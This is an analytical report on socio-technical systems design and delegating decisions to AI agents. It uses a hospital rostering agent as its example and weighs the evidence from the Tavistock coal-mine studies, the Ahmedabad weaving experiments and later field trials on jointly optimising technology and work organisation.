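# Socio-technical systems design and the delegation of autonomy to machines

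## What is a socio-technical system, and what does it mean to delegate autonomy to a machine?

A socio-technical system is a group of people and the technology they work with, treated as one system because each depends on the other to get the work done. The idea dates from the 1950s, when researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London studied how British coal miners worked, and it has since spread to information systems design and other fields. In practice, it means that whoever changes a workplace's technology should redesign the working arrangements at the same time. This advice was developed for machines that did tasks. Some machines now also make decisions, and how well the advice applies to them is an open question.

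Suppose the charge nurse on a hospital ward, who runs the shift, has always drawn up the monthly roster in a spreadsheet, and the nurses have swapped shifts by asking each other. The hospital then buys an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps without a person directing each one. The agent collects leave requests, checks them against the staffing rules, sends messages to find cover for gaps and publishes the finished roster.

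The technical subsystem of this ward consists of the agent, the staff database, the phones and the procedure for reporting sick. The social subsystem consists of the nurses, their skills, their overtime pay, who may overrule whom, and the unwritten rule that anyone who worked last Christmas has this one off. Both subsystems operate in an environment of flu seasons, labour law and hospital budgets. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, divide a work system in much the same way and stress that it is open, meaning that it exchanges things with its surroundings and has to keep adjusting to them. The border between the subsystems is not clear-cut. Abbas and Michael count skills as technical, along with tools and devices, though a nurse who moves to another ward takes her skills with her but not the tools.

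The division is useful because some faults belong to neither side alone. They occur even though the software works as its makers intended and the nurses are doing nothing wrong. Nobody entered the Christmas rule into the database, so the agent gives the same nurse the Christmas shift two years running. It also fills gaps with whoever answers first, so more of the overtime goes to nurses who keep their phones at hand.

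### Automation, technical autonomy and delegation

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person used to do. *Automation*, a textbook chapter for students of human–computer interaction, defines it slightly more broadly, to include work a person "conceivably could" do, even if nobody ever has. Technical autonomy, by contrast, is the freedom a machine has to choose how it carries out its assigned task.

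Delegation means handing a task to another party together with some authority to decide how to do it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which examines how such handovers go wrong, treats this authority as the distinctive part, because people who use AI agents give up much of their say over how a task is done as well as its execution. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires more for what it calls intelligent delegation. The handover must include responsibility and accountability as well as authority, with clear roles, clear boundaries and some way for the parties to establish trust. By that standard, a hospital that switches on a rostering agent without stating any limits has delegated the task badly.

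Automation and technical autonomy are easily confused. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) puts them on separate axes, each with five levels. The automation axis measures how much of the joint work the machine does, and the autonomy axis measures how independently it does that share.

| Level | Automation | Technical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine suggests options; a person chooses | The same input always gives the same output, and a person can follow every step |
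| 2 | The machine picks one option and acts if a person approves | The same input gives the same output, but nobody can follow every step |
| 3 | The machine acts unless a person vetoes | The same input can give different outputs |
| 4 | The machine acts, then informs a person | The machine also learns from experience |
| 5 | The machine acts and informs nobody | The machine also gathers new data or works with other systems, with no preset limit on its input |

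Four of the automation levels come from Endsley's 1987 work on aircraft cockpits, and Simmler and Frischknecht added the one where the machine acts first and reports afterwards. They left out purely manual work because it involves no collaboration to classify. The autonomy levels depend on four yes-or-no questions: whether a person can trace how the machine gets from input to output, whether the same input always leads to the same output, whether the machine can learn, and whether it can widen its own input by collecting data or cooperating with other systems.

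A thermostat with a fixed rule ranks at the top for automation and at the bottom for autonomy. It turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 without informing anyone, and it follows the same rule every day. A self-driving car, Simmler and Frischknecht's example, also ranks at the top for automation because nobody needs to intervene. Its autonomy depends on its software, which may always turn the same information into the same predefined output, or may learn as the car drives and exchange data with other machines.

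The ward's agent is harder to place. Its level of automation is a setting. The hospital can make it wait for the charge nurse's approval (level 2) or let it publish the roster and notify her (level 4), without changing the underlying model. The agent scores high on technical autonomy. Such agents usually run on a large language model, an AI system that produces text, and nobody can fully trace how the model arrives at a roster. The same requests may produce a different roster on another day, and the agent takes in whatever the nurses write to it. But if it keeps no memory from month to month, it is open without being able to learn, and the scale has no level for that. The scale covers only five of the sixteen combinations that its four yes-or-no questions allow. Simmler and Frischknecht concede that treating the properties as yes-or-no is a simplification, since each comes in degrees.

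A bigger problem with the autonomy axis is that all four questions bear on how well an observer can predict and trace the machine, which is at best a stand-in for the machine's freedom to choose. Simmler and Frischknecht's example of level 3 is a program with a deliberate element of chance. A rostering program that settled ties with a random number would therefore rank above every fixed program, although it has no freedom to choose how to build a roster. Traceability may well be the right measure for a lawyer who must reconstruct an accident, but a manager deciding how much to hand over needs to know what the machine is free to do.

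### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were grading machines by their autonomy long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their study of underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, in places too deep or dangerous for divers. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting the person. The useful arrangements lay in between. For example, an operator might record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, start the sequence with one button and then watch, ready to pull the control stick and take back control of the arm.

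In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the single ladder into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage. The ward's agent might collect every leave request and calculate every gap by itself, offer the charge nurse three rosters, then publish the one she picks. Automation is high at three stages and low at the choice of action, and a single score for the whole agent would hide that she still chooses. They also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which any socio-technical designer would accept.

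*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces a line from Sheridan and Verplank's ladder through the levels of driving automation to current scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one of these scales, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted directly from the driving levels. *Defining AI Agents* also observes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test what an agent is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead grades an agent by the role left to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

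Such scales provide a convenient vocabulary, but they may not predict very well what people do at work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by their fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that the models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also accept his explanation that the outcome probably depends on more than how an operator processes information.

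They also leave out who gave the machine its authority, and on what terms. Two hospital wards might each have an agent that publishes the roster and then sends a notice. In one, the charge nurse assigned the agent the job, capped the overtime it could assign and set the arrangement to lapse after three months. In the other, the supplier shipped the agent with automatic publishing switched on, and nobody at the hospital remembers agreeing to it. Both agents have the same level of automation, but the difference matters when the night shift is two nurses short and someone has to find out who can change the setting.

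Some recent designs write down the terms of delegation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives it a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and permits it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) judges any such arrangement by whether the agent's authority matches its task and whether someone can see a consequential change before it takes effect.

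*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes some terms of delegation, but only between one agent and one user. At its approver level, the user can specify beforehand when the agent must stop and ask. At the observer level, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. On a ward, the person who sets the conditions may work in the IT department, and the people affected by the roster may have no access to the settings.

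### Whose autonomy?

So far, this report has used "autonomy" to describe machines. The socio-technical literature first applied the word to work groups, where "responsible autonomy" means a group's authority to organise its own task, together with its responsibility for the whole result. Philosophers apply it to persons and mean the capacity to decide and act on one's own reasons. Simmler and Frischknecht note that Kant's version requires the power to make laws for oneself. Engineers mean something far less demanding when they call a machine autonomous.

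Simmler and Frischknecht deliberately leave human autonomy out of their taxonomy. They take it as given and consider it more substantial than any autonomy a machine could reach, so they see no value in dividing it into levels. This is reasonable for classifying machines but not for designing a hospital ward, because one of the things the agent changes is how much nurses can decide for themselves.

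On a single scale from manual to automatic, any autonomy the machine gains is lost by a person, and cases that fit this view are easy to find. Suppose the agent publishes the roster overnight and accepts changes only through a form. The nurses lose the authority to settle swaps among themselves. An individual nurse whose son is ill also can no longer just tell a colleague and be home within the hour, because she has to find a category on the form that fits. Technology and Society's *The Next Generation of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017), an editorial on intelligent technology and self-organising systems, warns of this loss of "wriggle room", meaning space for common sense and for forgiving a breach of policy on principle.

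The same editorial expects that such technology could equally help people to organise themselves. Suppose the ward's charge nurse used to check every swap by hand against the rules on rest and minimum staffing, and so allowed few. The hospital now has the agent check swaps in seconds, and any swap that passes stands. The agent acts without anyone's approval, but the nurses as a group control more of their own roster than before. The software could be identical in both versions of the story, which differ in who may decide a swap.

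A group can gain autonomy without every member gaining it. Nurses who set their own roster can pressure the newest nurse into taking the night shifts, and she may have had more freedom under a charge nurse who divided them evenly. A hospital that promises its staff "more autonomy" from an AI system hasn't specified whether the group or each individual will gain it.

### The claim and its rival

The claim examined here is that a work system performs well only if people design its technology and social arrangements together, even when they delegate decisions as well as tasks to the machine. Socio-technical writers call the aim of such design "joint optimisation".

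Eric Trist, a founder of the theory, called the opposing view the technological imperative. In his comparison of the two, which Abbas and Michael reproduce, the old way of thinking treats a worker as an extension of the machine and an expendable spare part, splits jobs into the smallest possible pieces and keeps control with supervisors and specialists. Trist was describing a view he opposed. A defender would say that good technology succeeds whatever the organisation around it, because people adapt to tools that work, and organisations that refuse to adapt lose ground to those that do.

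This position has some merit, since thermostats work even in badly run buildings. Capable AI agents may strengthen it, because an agent that can ask the nurses how they handle Christmas, and remember the answer, does some of the work of fitting the system to the workplace that a designer would otherwise have to do. But someone still has to decide whether the agent may ask, whose answer counts when two nurses disagree, and who can overrule the result. A better model might suggest sensible answers to these questions, but it cannot give itself the authority to impose them.

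The technological imperative predicts that the same machine will perform about equally well in two workplaces that divide tasks, pay and authority differently, while the socio-technical claim predicts a difference in performance large enough to matter to whoever pays for the machine.

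## What did the coal-mine studies find?

Researchers had an early chance to check those predictions in British coal mines, because some neighbouring pits used the same machinery but divided tasks, pay and authority very differently. A team from the Tavistock Institute compared two such coal faces and found a large difference in performance. It is much less clear which part of the working arrangements produced that difference.

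### From small groups to the longwall

Before mechanisation, miners worked in small groups, each doing the whole job of getting coal from its own part of the seam. Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner whom the Institute was training as a researcher, described these groups in a 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. They pointed out that nobody outside a group could supervise it continuously the way a foreman might in a factory. The miners had to run the job themselves, which Trist and Bamforth called responsible autonomy.

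The longwall method, which spread with the machinery, replaced the small workplaces with long ones and divided the job among specialists. The longwalls that the Tavistock team later compared each had two 80-yard faces, one on either side of a tunnel. The men aimed to complete a three-shift cycle every day. On one shift, cuttermen used an electric machine to cut a slot beneath the coal, scufflers cleared out the slot, and a driller prepared the coal for blasting. On the next, fillers shovelled the loose coal onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof as they went. Pullers then moved the conveyor and the steel roof supports forward, while stonemen extended the tunnels. If a shift fell behind, its unfinished work obstructed the next one. The pits also raised coal to the surface on only two of the three shifts, which limited the time for catching up.

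*Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, describes the 1951 paper's subject as a change in technology that tore apart the miners' social structure. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that afterwards large numbers of men each did a single task, and supervisors, who had become coercive, had to coordinate them. By his account, productivity in the newly nationalised industry was not keeping pace with mechanisation, absence averaged 20 per cent, disputes were frequent, and men were leaving for factory jobs despite higher wages and better amenities in the mines. These troubles fit Trist and Bamforth's explanation but don't establish it, since a man might prefer a factory to a mine however the shifts were organised.

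More persuasive evidence came from the South Yorkshire colliery where Bamforth used to work. In one seam, the Haighmoor, miners had formed groups that exchanged tasks and shifts and largely managed themselves. They told the researchers that they had adapted practices from before mechanisation to the new conditions. Trist remembered lower absence, fewer accidents and higher productivity there than in the conventional parts of the pit. But better roof control had also made it possible to work shorter faces in the seam, so the effect of the new working arrangements could not be separated from that of the technical change.

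Trist's history, in which mechanisation destroyed the autonomous groups and the Haighmoor miners rediscovered them, may also be too simple. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray conclude that group autonomy in British mines survived both new machinery and changes in pay systems. They argue that miners lost it when full automation brought surveillance systems that let managers monitor the work. Both histories could be partly right. Even on an ordinary longwall, men still worked in small, close groups that shared their earnings, but each group was now responsible for one task instead of the whole job.

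### Two faces with the same cutting technology

The later comparison removed much of the uncertainty about technology. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits in north-west Durham. The longwalls had similar geology and haulage, the same cutting technology and an identical set of roles. Trist and colleagues were studying several mining methods in the area, at different levels of mechanisation.

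One longwall was organised conventionally. Its 38 face workers belonged to 14 groups, each with its own paynote, a wage statement covering the whole group. Apart from the driller, each group did one main task on one face or in one tunnel, and was neither responsible nor paid for anything else. The other longwall was "composite". Its 41 men shared one paynote equally and were jointly responsible for the whole cycle. They devised their own rotation, so the average man worked at 3.6 main tasks and with 5.5 different groups, compared with one of each on the conventional face.

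| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absence, as a percentage of possible shifts | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Cycles lagging at the end of the filling shift, per cent | 69 | 5 |
| Weeks before the first lost cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output, tons per manshift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a percentage of estimated potential, without an allowance for haulage | 67 | 95 |
| Output as a percentage of estimated potential, with the allowance | 78 | 95 |

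The composite face's 51 per cent lead in productivity by raw tonnage is misleading because conditions on the two faces differed. The composite face had 26 inches of coal and 6 inches of band, the layers of stone that miners had to handle along with the coal. The conventional face had 21 inches of coal and 1½ inches of band, and its less effective haulage caused more interruptions.

Trist and colleagues estimated what each face would have produced at 100 per cent efficiency in its own conditions, and expressed its actual output as a share of that potential. The composite face produced 5.3 tons a manshift out of a potential 5.6, or 95 per cent. The conventional face produced 3.5 tons out of a potential 4.5, or 78 per cent. Without an allowance for poor haulage, the conventional face reached 67 per cent, which implies a potential of about 5.2 tons, so the figure of 4.5 must already include that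 allowance.

After full adjustment, the composite face performed about 22 per cent better relative to its potential, less than half the raw advantage. The adjustment may favour the conventional face too much, because conventional working caused some of the haulage trouble. Managers kept taking men off haulage maintenance to help faces that had fallen behind. If all of the haulage trouble is counted against conventional working, the advantage is about 42 per cent.

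Trist and colleagues give no formula for either estimate of potential, so a reader cannot check them. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong to account for the entire gap. To close it, the conventional face's potential would have to be about 3.7 tons rather than 4.5.

The absence figures also need some caution. Absence among face workers averaged 12 per cent across the whole pit that contained the composite face. About two-thirds of the gap between the conventional face's 20.0 per cent and the composite face's 8.2 per cent therefore lies between the conventional face and that pit's average, and could reflect some other difference between the pits. The exact number of weeks before a lost cut (a failure to complete a scheduled cycle) is also weak evidence, because each face had only one such run. The lag in the cycle is better evidence, since it recurred day after day and the researchers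 could trace its source.

### How one group made work for the next

The men on the conventional face had little financial reason to care what happened after their own task. Cuttermen were paid by the yard cut, so they didn't worry about coal they left for the fillers to dig out. Fillers concentrated on tons filled and set roof supports in ways that made trouble for the pullers. The pullers left old supports in the track of the cutting machine.

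The face workers spent 32 per cent of their time on work outside the normal cycle. The pullers spent 62 per cent, partly because the fillers left an average of 11 per cent of the coal on the face and somebody had to clear it before the conveyor could move. Trist and colleagues judged that only 7 of the 32 percentage points were unavoidable. They attributed the other 25 to work that one group made for another, and called the pattern "the institution of made work".

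That 25 per cent looks too high if it covers only the harm one group's carelessness did to the next. Trist and colleagues also report that cuttermen, scufflers and the driller had spare time because their main tasks did not fill a shift, and that broken conveyor belts and shortages of tubs delayed the fillers. The spare time was still a loss caused by dividing the work so strictly, because a man on a conventional face who finished early could not start on another group's task, which meant the cycle could fall behind schedule but not get ahead of it.

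The men who inherited the extra work disliked it, but management paid them for it, so the group that caused the problem came under little pressure to change. The groups competed quietly for money from the same budget, because competing too openly would have damaged their solidarity against management. Made work allowed several groups to earn more without quarrelling, and Trist and colleagues thought the men were largely unaware that they were colluding in it.

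The composite agreement removed this incentive. It gave the men a fixed minimum that covered any extra work they created, and made 42 per cent of their possible earnings depend on output. A careless cutterman now lost money himself, and he might have to do the clearing up the next fortnight. Work outside the cycle fell below 1 per cent of face time. Each shift went on to the next task when it finished its own, and 22 per cent of cycles were ahead of schedule when the filling shift ended, compared with none on the conventional face.

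The difference extended to the supervisors. On the conventional face, deputies, the first-line officials, spent most of their time dealing with emergencies and bargaining over payments. Settling the men's pay for one quarter involved 170 separate items, compared with seven under the composite agreement. The overmen, one rank higher, moved men and tubs around to get out as much coal as they could that day. At night they took men off repairs to help faces that had fallen behind, and the neglected repairs then caused more interruptions.

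Deputies on the composite face had more time for safety and for planning what the face would need. Some felt their jobs had vanished, but most adjusted. One of the three overmen was no longer needed, and the pit manager said, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

Managers of the conventional seam did not believe at first that its organisation was causing the trouble. They had recommended the seam to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation, but now called it a special case because several faces were near the end of their lives and had received little investment. Some months later the researchers visited newer faces in the same seam. They found fewer haulage problems, but fillers were still leaving coal behind, though less often. The visit gave the organisational explanation some support beyond the original pair of faces, but it was far from a second full comparison.

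### A comparison of two composite panels

The researchers also compared the composite longwall with its neighbour, which had a less complete form of the same organisation. They reasoned that if composite working was better, a team that kept some conventional habits should do slightly worse than one that had dropped them. The two panels, as miners called such longwall units, were in the same pit and used the same technology, haulage and pay agreement. Each team had chosen its own members and shared its earnings equally.

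On No. 1 Panel, men tended to keep to one main task and one workplace, and the team divided itself between the two faces. On No. 2 Panel, which was the composite face in the earlier comparison, men alternated every fortnight between filling and the pulling or stonework shift, and moved freely between the faces.

The gap in output between the two panels was small. During the first three of four five-month phases, No. 1 Panel extracted over 93 per cent of the coal that the researchers estimated it could have extracted, and No. 2 Panel over 95 per cent. In the last phase, when conditions deteriorated, the figures fell to 87 and 90 per cent. The difference amounted to 20 or 30 tons a week, but it appeared so regularly that Trist and colleagues ruled out chance. No. 2 Panel was therefore consistently better, but this doesn't establish that rotation was the reason, since the teams also consisted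 of different men.

In the last phase, a larger difference appeared in how the teams coped with strain. The coal had become thinner, the stone thicker and the usable shift shorter, and each filler had to handle 17.5 tons per shift. One-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel but hardly changed on No. 2.

The teams dealt differently with work that had fallen behind. Men on No. 1 Panel insisted on clearing any lag within the shift that inherited it, however hard that was, because they did not want to pass it on to their workmates. No. 2 Panel spread the extra work over two or three shifts. Its men had worked all of those shifts and knew what each could reasonably manage. They also spread the strain over more people by moving between work groups more than twice as often as the men on No. 1 Panel.

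When conditions got worse, No. 2 Panel rotated its members between jobs less often. It reserved the most critical jobs for its most experienced men and kept less experienced or less fit members in safer positions. The team's authority to change its own rotation may have been as useful as the rotation itself.

### Pay, rotation or self-management?

Trist and colleagues conceded that they had compared only one conventional face with one composite face. They expected the better conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones, and claimed to have established the direction of the difference but not its size.

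The measured gain probably overstates what an average mine could have achieved. The people involved regarded the conventional face's output as normal for its conditions and the composite face's as above normal, so the comparison was between a typical conventional face and a good composite one. Senior managers also supported composite working and helped keep a year of difficult negotiations from breaking down. The pit planned to get half of its coal from the two composite panels with a fifth of its face workers, which gave managers a strong reason to keep those panels well supplied. Self-management did not always work. The manager who could forget about these faces spent a great deal of his time on another panel, where the group failed to regulate itself.

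Even if the working arrangements caused the whole difference, several of them changed together. The composite men shared their pay, rotated between tasks, chose their team-mates and managed the cycle themselves. Comparing the two composite panels helps a little to separate these effects, because No. 1 Panel had the same pay agreement and much less rotation, yet its output was only 2 or 3 per cent lower. Rotation seems to have mattered more for absence under strain than for output. The comparison may understate the value of rotation, since the men on No. 1 Panel had also learned several jobs and carried on with the next task when they finished their own.

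Shared pay is therefore a serious alternative to self-management as an explanation for the results. The industrial relations scholar John Kelly later raised the same possibility about socio-technical experiments in general. The conventional pay system rewarded men for clearing up messes and let others profit from making them. A manager might have removed most of the waste by paying all 38 men for completed cycles, without letting them organise their own work.

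The socio-technical reply is that the new pay would have been much less effective with the old job boundaries. A cutterman who shared in the panel's earnings would have had a reason to leave a clean face, but if he finished early he still couldn't have started on the next group's task without permission and the skill to do it. This argument is plausible, and it would explain why the composite cycle could get ahead of schedule as well as avoid delay. To test it, the researchers would have needed a face with one shared paynote and the old division of tasks, and neither of their comparisons included one.

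## What does joint optimisation claim, and did later tests bear it out?

The coal-mine researchers could not separate the effects of shared pay and self-management. Socio-technical writers went on to make a claim about changes like these, whose effects depend on each other. They argued that the best technology for a job depends on how the work is organised, and vice versa, so anyone who settles one before considering the other may miss the best combination.

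Trist recalls that the Tavistock researchers first spoke of finding the best match between people and equipment. His colleague Fred Emery restated this as "joint optimisation" during a Norwegian project on industrial democracy in the 1960s. Emery reasoned that the technical and social subsystems obey different laws, because machines follow the laws of nature while people have their own purposes, but that neither subsystem can make a product without the other. Trist concluded that optimising either one alone will leave the whole performing worse than it could. He states this as a universal rule, but whether it holds depends on how the two subsystems affect each other.

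### A worked example

Suppose a factory can use technology A or B, and can keep its old organisation or adopt a new one. These are invented figures for its daily output under each combination.

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technology A | 80 | 70 |
| Technology B | 75 | 100 |

The factory starts with technology A and the old organisation, and its output is 80. Its manager tries technology B, sees output fall to 75 and sends the machines back. The next year she tries the new organisation with technology A, sees output fall to 70 and drops that too. She ran both trials properly and read both results correctly, but she will never get above 80 by changing one thing at a time, whereas changing both together would have raised output to 100.

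The interaction is the difference between what technology B adds under the new organisation and what it adds under the old one. It adds 30 under the new organisation and loses 5 under the old, so the interaction is 35. If f(T, O) is the output with technology T and organisation O, the same sum is:

f(B, new) − f(B, old) − f(A, new) + f(A, old) = 100 − 75 − 70 + 80 = 35

If technology and organisation did not interact, switching to technology B would always lower output by 5 units, and switching to the new organisation would always lower it by 10. Changing both would give 65, so the manager would be right to keep the current arrangement, which gives 80. Trist's conclusion fails whenever output is just the sum of a contribution from the technology and one from the organisation, because the manager can then find the best pair by choosing the best of each separately.

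A manager who makes one change at a time can still reach the best combination, even when technology and organisation interact. Suppose technology B gave 85 under the old organisation, technology A gave 82 under the new one, and both changes together gave 100. The interaction would be 13, but each change alone would raise output from the original 80, so she could reach 100 in either order. She gets stuck only if each change lowers output on its own but the two together raise it.

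This stronger condition also has the advantage of not depending on the unit of measurement. If a new machine and a new organisation each double output, it might be 10 tons with neither, 20 with either one and 40 with both. Measured in tons, there is an interaction of 10. Measured in percentages, there is none, since each change doubles output regardless of the other. But a drop from 80 to 75 is still a drop in any unit.

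A large interaction also means that no single figure captures how much of an improvement is "social". Suppose output rises from 80 to 100 units. If the factory changes its technology first, the new technology loses 5 units and the reorganisation then gains 25. If it reorganises first, the reorganisation loses 10 units and the new technology then gains 30. A consultant who led the reorganisation could therefore be credited with gaining 25 units or blamed for losing 10, depending on whether the new machines were already in place. Averaging the two orders attributes 7.5 units to the reorganisation and 12.5 to the technology, but that split is only an accounting convention.

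The manager can make the two changes at different times. She could install technology B in March and reorganise in June, as long as she plans both together and the factory can survive on 75 in between.

### Complementarity and equal weight

Economists call two choices complementary when making one raises the return on making the other. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used this idea in 1990 to explain why modern manufacturers tended to change their machinery, product lines, stock levels and working practices together. Trist used similar language when he warned that a badly matched system would leave its "complementarities" unrealised, but the economists added a condition that someone could check.

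They also allowed for the opposite case, in which one choice makes the other matter less. If technology A gave 80 under the old organisation and 95 under the new, while technology B gave 95 and 100, the interaction would be −10. The better machine would partly make up for poor organisation. This moderate version of the technological imperative may be true of some machines.

Enid Mumford, who applied the approach to office computing, gives joint optimisation a different meaning in *The story of socio-technical design* (2006). She held that designers should give the social and the technical equal weight whenever possible, and tied this to two values, making work more humane and workplaces more democratic. The arithmetic requires neither value, since the figures would still work if the column headed "new organisation" stood for stricter supervision.

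Someone might reasonably think that workers deserve a say in their jobs even if that lowers output somewhat, and no productivity figure could refute this view. The problem arises only when a writer uses evidence for the performance claim to support the moral one. Mumford also draws the boundary between the social and technical systems differently from Trist, counting the structure of the work as part of the technical system. An effect that Trist would describe as an interaction between machine and organisation could then count as purely technical.

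### Weaving sheds in Ahmedabad

The first trial outside mining took place at a textile company in Ahmedabad, India. In *From Ahmedabad to TCBL*, an evaluator's look back at the project, Junge reports that the company had installed automatic looms at one mill without improving performance. A. K. Rice of the Tavistock Institute arrived as a consultant in 1953. Through an interpreter, he mentioned the idea of making a group of workers responsible for a group of looms. By Trist's account, he did no more than that, and the workers came back the next day with their own scheme.

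The old system had divided workers into rigid categories. Under the new one, each group shared out its tasks as it saw fit and earned bonuses for the quantity and quality of its cloth. Performance improved. The result looks like the bottom row of the worked example, since the new looms achieved little under the old organisation and much more under the new one. But nobody tried group working on the old looms. If it would have helped as much there, the two changes did not interact, and the company could have made them in either order.

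A second experiment, with traditional looms, did not settle this. Rice (1958) explains in *Productivity and Social Organization* that he changed the technology and the organisation at the same time, so the combination is still missing. He acknowledged that he was working on urgent problems for a client, had little evidence beyond the company's ordinary production records and could not isolate one change from everything else. The traditional shed also took far longer to accept its changes than the automatic one. Rice divides its reorganisation into nine phases, each lasting between 10 and 104 days. The worked example leaves out the time needed to move from one combination to another.

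Eric Miller, a colleague of Rice's, followed up the experiments in the 1970s. Junge reports that three of the four sites still showed improvements. Trist, also drawing on Miller, recalls that the automatic sheds kept the group method and their high performance, while the non-automatic sheds gradually returned to conventional working. The two summaries don't quite agree, possibly because Junge counts sites that performed better and Trist describes how people worked.

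Group working may have suited automatic looms better, which would be evidence of an interaction, but there are other possible explanations. Trist reports that in the non-automatic sheds training lapsed, new middle managers knew little about the original change, and senior managers turned their attention to marketing and diversification. A badly run shed also has more room to improve, whatever looms it uses, and Miller suggested that the size of the gain depended on how well a site had performed beforehand.

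The method did not spread to other mills in the city. The leader of the textile union told Trist this was because the other owners did not want to share power. Their reluctance may have been rational, because the combination that produces the most cloth isn't necessarily the one an owner prefers.

Half a century later, the economists Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in the same industry, described in *Does management matter?* The team included John Roberts, who had helped to develop the theory of complementarity. They gave free consulting on management practices to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with control plants. Average productivity rose by 11 per cent. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, gives a higher figure of 16.6 per cent for the first year and reports that quality defects fell by roughly half.

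Random assignment makes this much better evidence than Rice's that organisation affects output. But the experiment changed management without also varying the machines, so it can't show an interaction between the two. The treatment also doesn't much resemble the Ahmedabad groups, because consultants introduced long-established production engineering methods such as routine maintenance and incentive schemes. The plants did become less centralised, though, which Bloom and colleagues attribute to a better flow of information.

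### Reviews and field experiments

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989) pools the results of 17 field studies. Productivity rose more where firms formed fully autonomous work groups than where groups had partial autonomy or none. It also rose more where firms increased financial incentives, and more outside the United States. The review concludes from the way productivity varied with project length that the gains were not a Hawthorne effect, meaning a temporary improvement that occurs because people know they are receiving special attention.

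Projects that changed the technology as well as the organisation had smaller productivity gains than projects that left the technology unchanged. If the best results come from changing both, as joint optimisation claims, one might expect the opposite.

Researchers may have taken their measurements too soon, since new machinery disrupts work for a while, as it did in Ahmedabad. Engineers may also have picked the machine before anyone thought about the jobs, so that both were changed but not chosen together. But these explanations came after the result, and if the theory can explain either outcome, neither outcome is evidence for it. The comparison covers only 17 studies, divided several ways, so it is weak evidence for or against the theory.

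Rice, Trist and Emery were reporting on projects they had helped to run, and consultants have little reason to publish their failures. Studies with a comparison group are more useful. The Healthy Work Campaign (2019) summarises one from an English factory, where a steering group of workers and managers planned more autonomous jobs and university researchers evaluated the result. Motivation, performance, job satisfaction and mental health all appeared to improve. Another shift in the same department kept its supervisor and fixed tasks for 12 months, then asked for the new arrangement and got it. The request suggests that the new jobs appealed to workers who had seen them up close, but granting it ended the comparison.

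A longer field experiment, published in 1986, had less encouraging results. Toby Wall and three colleagues followed autonomous work groups in a British factory for several years. The workers found the work itself more satisfying, and continued to do so, but they did not perform measurably better. The company saved money mainly because it needed fewer supervisors. In a survey of research on team-based work, Morgeson and colleagues class the results of this experiment and two other studies as mixed, those of three studies as positive, and those of one as negative. They suspect that many organisations adopted teams because teams were in fashion.

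### Was it the pay?

A company that saves money by removing supervisors has not shown that autonomy makes people work better. Kelly (1979) raised a similar objection to socio-technical experiments. In *Job redesign*, he attributed most of the gains after job redesign to pay, control, the elimination of labour and improved methods. He thought that more interesting work explained the gains for only a minority of employees. He also rejected the idea that redesign served workers and employers equally, since it often meant harder work or job losses for workers. He tested this theory on published cases and his own material, and conceded that it had methodological shortcomings.

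Many of the best-known cases are open to the objection. The Ahmedabad weavers got a group bonus along with group working. Trist describes a similar mixture at the Standard Motor Company in Coventry in the early 1950s, where workers formed 15 large "gangs" that ran much of the shop floor. The company had only 70 foremen for 12,000 workers. It paid far higher wages than its competitors, yet had lower unit costs and introduced automated equipment much earlier. Trist saw this as a great success for self-regulation, but Kelly could point to the large bonus and the small number of foremen.

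A defender of joint optimisation can reply that pay is part of the social subsystem. Emery had included methods of payment in his 1959 list of social dimensions, long before Kelly wrote. If a new pay system raises output only when the technology and the jobs suit it, that supports joint optimisation, even if nobody finds the work more interesting. I think this reply succeeds, but a defender who makes it gives up the usual reason for expecting gains from autonomous groups. A manager could then achieve joint optimisation with a clever bonus scheme.

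One of Trist's mining cases is harder to explain by pay. In the East Midlands, a manager named W. V. Sheppard developed a method of continuous mining in which groups of 20 to 25 men did every job on a single shift. They all had several skills and earned the same day wage, with no bonus. Trist reports unusually high productivity and satisfaction. A group bonus can't explain these results, but the layout may explain much of them, because the mining method was also new.

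The regional union then negotiated special pay for the men who operated the new equipment, which broke up the unity of the groups. Bonuses for other classes of worker did further damage, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. The arrangement had depended on everyone earning the same, so extra pay, which is supposed to improve performance, helped to destroy it.

The most informative evidence on pay comes from a robotics line. *Operator work design and robotics system performance* (Wall, Jackson and Davids, 1992) compared 101 shifts before a new payment system with 127 shifts after it. The new system led operators to take more responsibility for dealing with faults, and the line's running time gradually increased. At first it increased because operators responded faster, which shortened each stoppage. Later it increased further because they were preventing faults.

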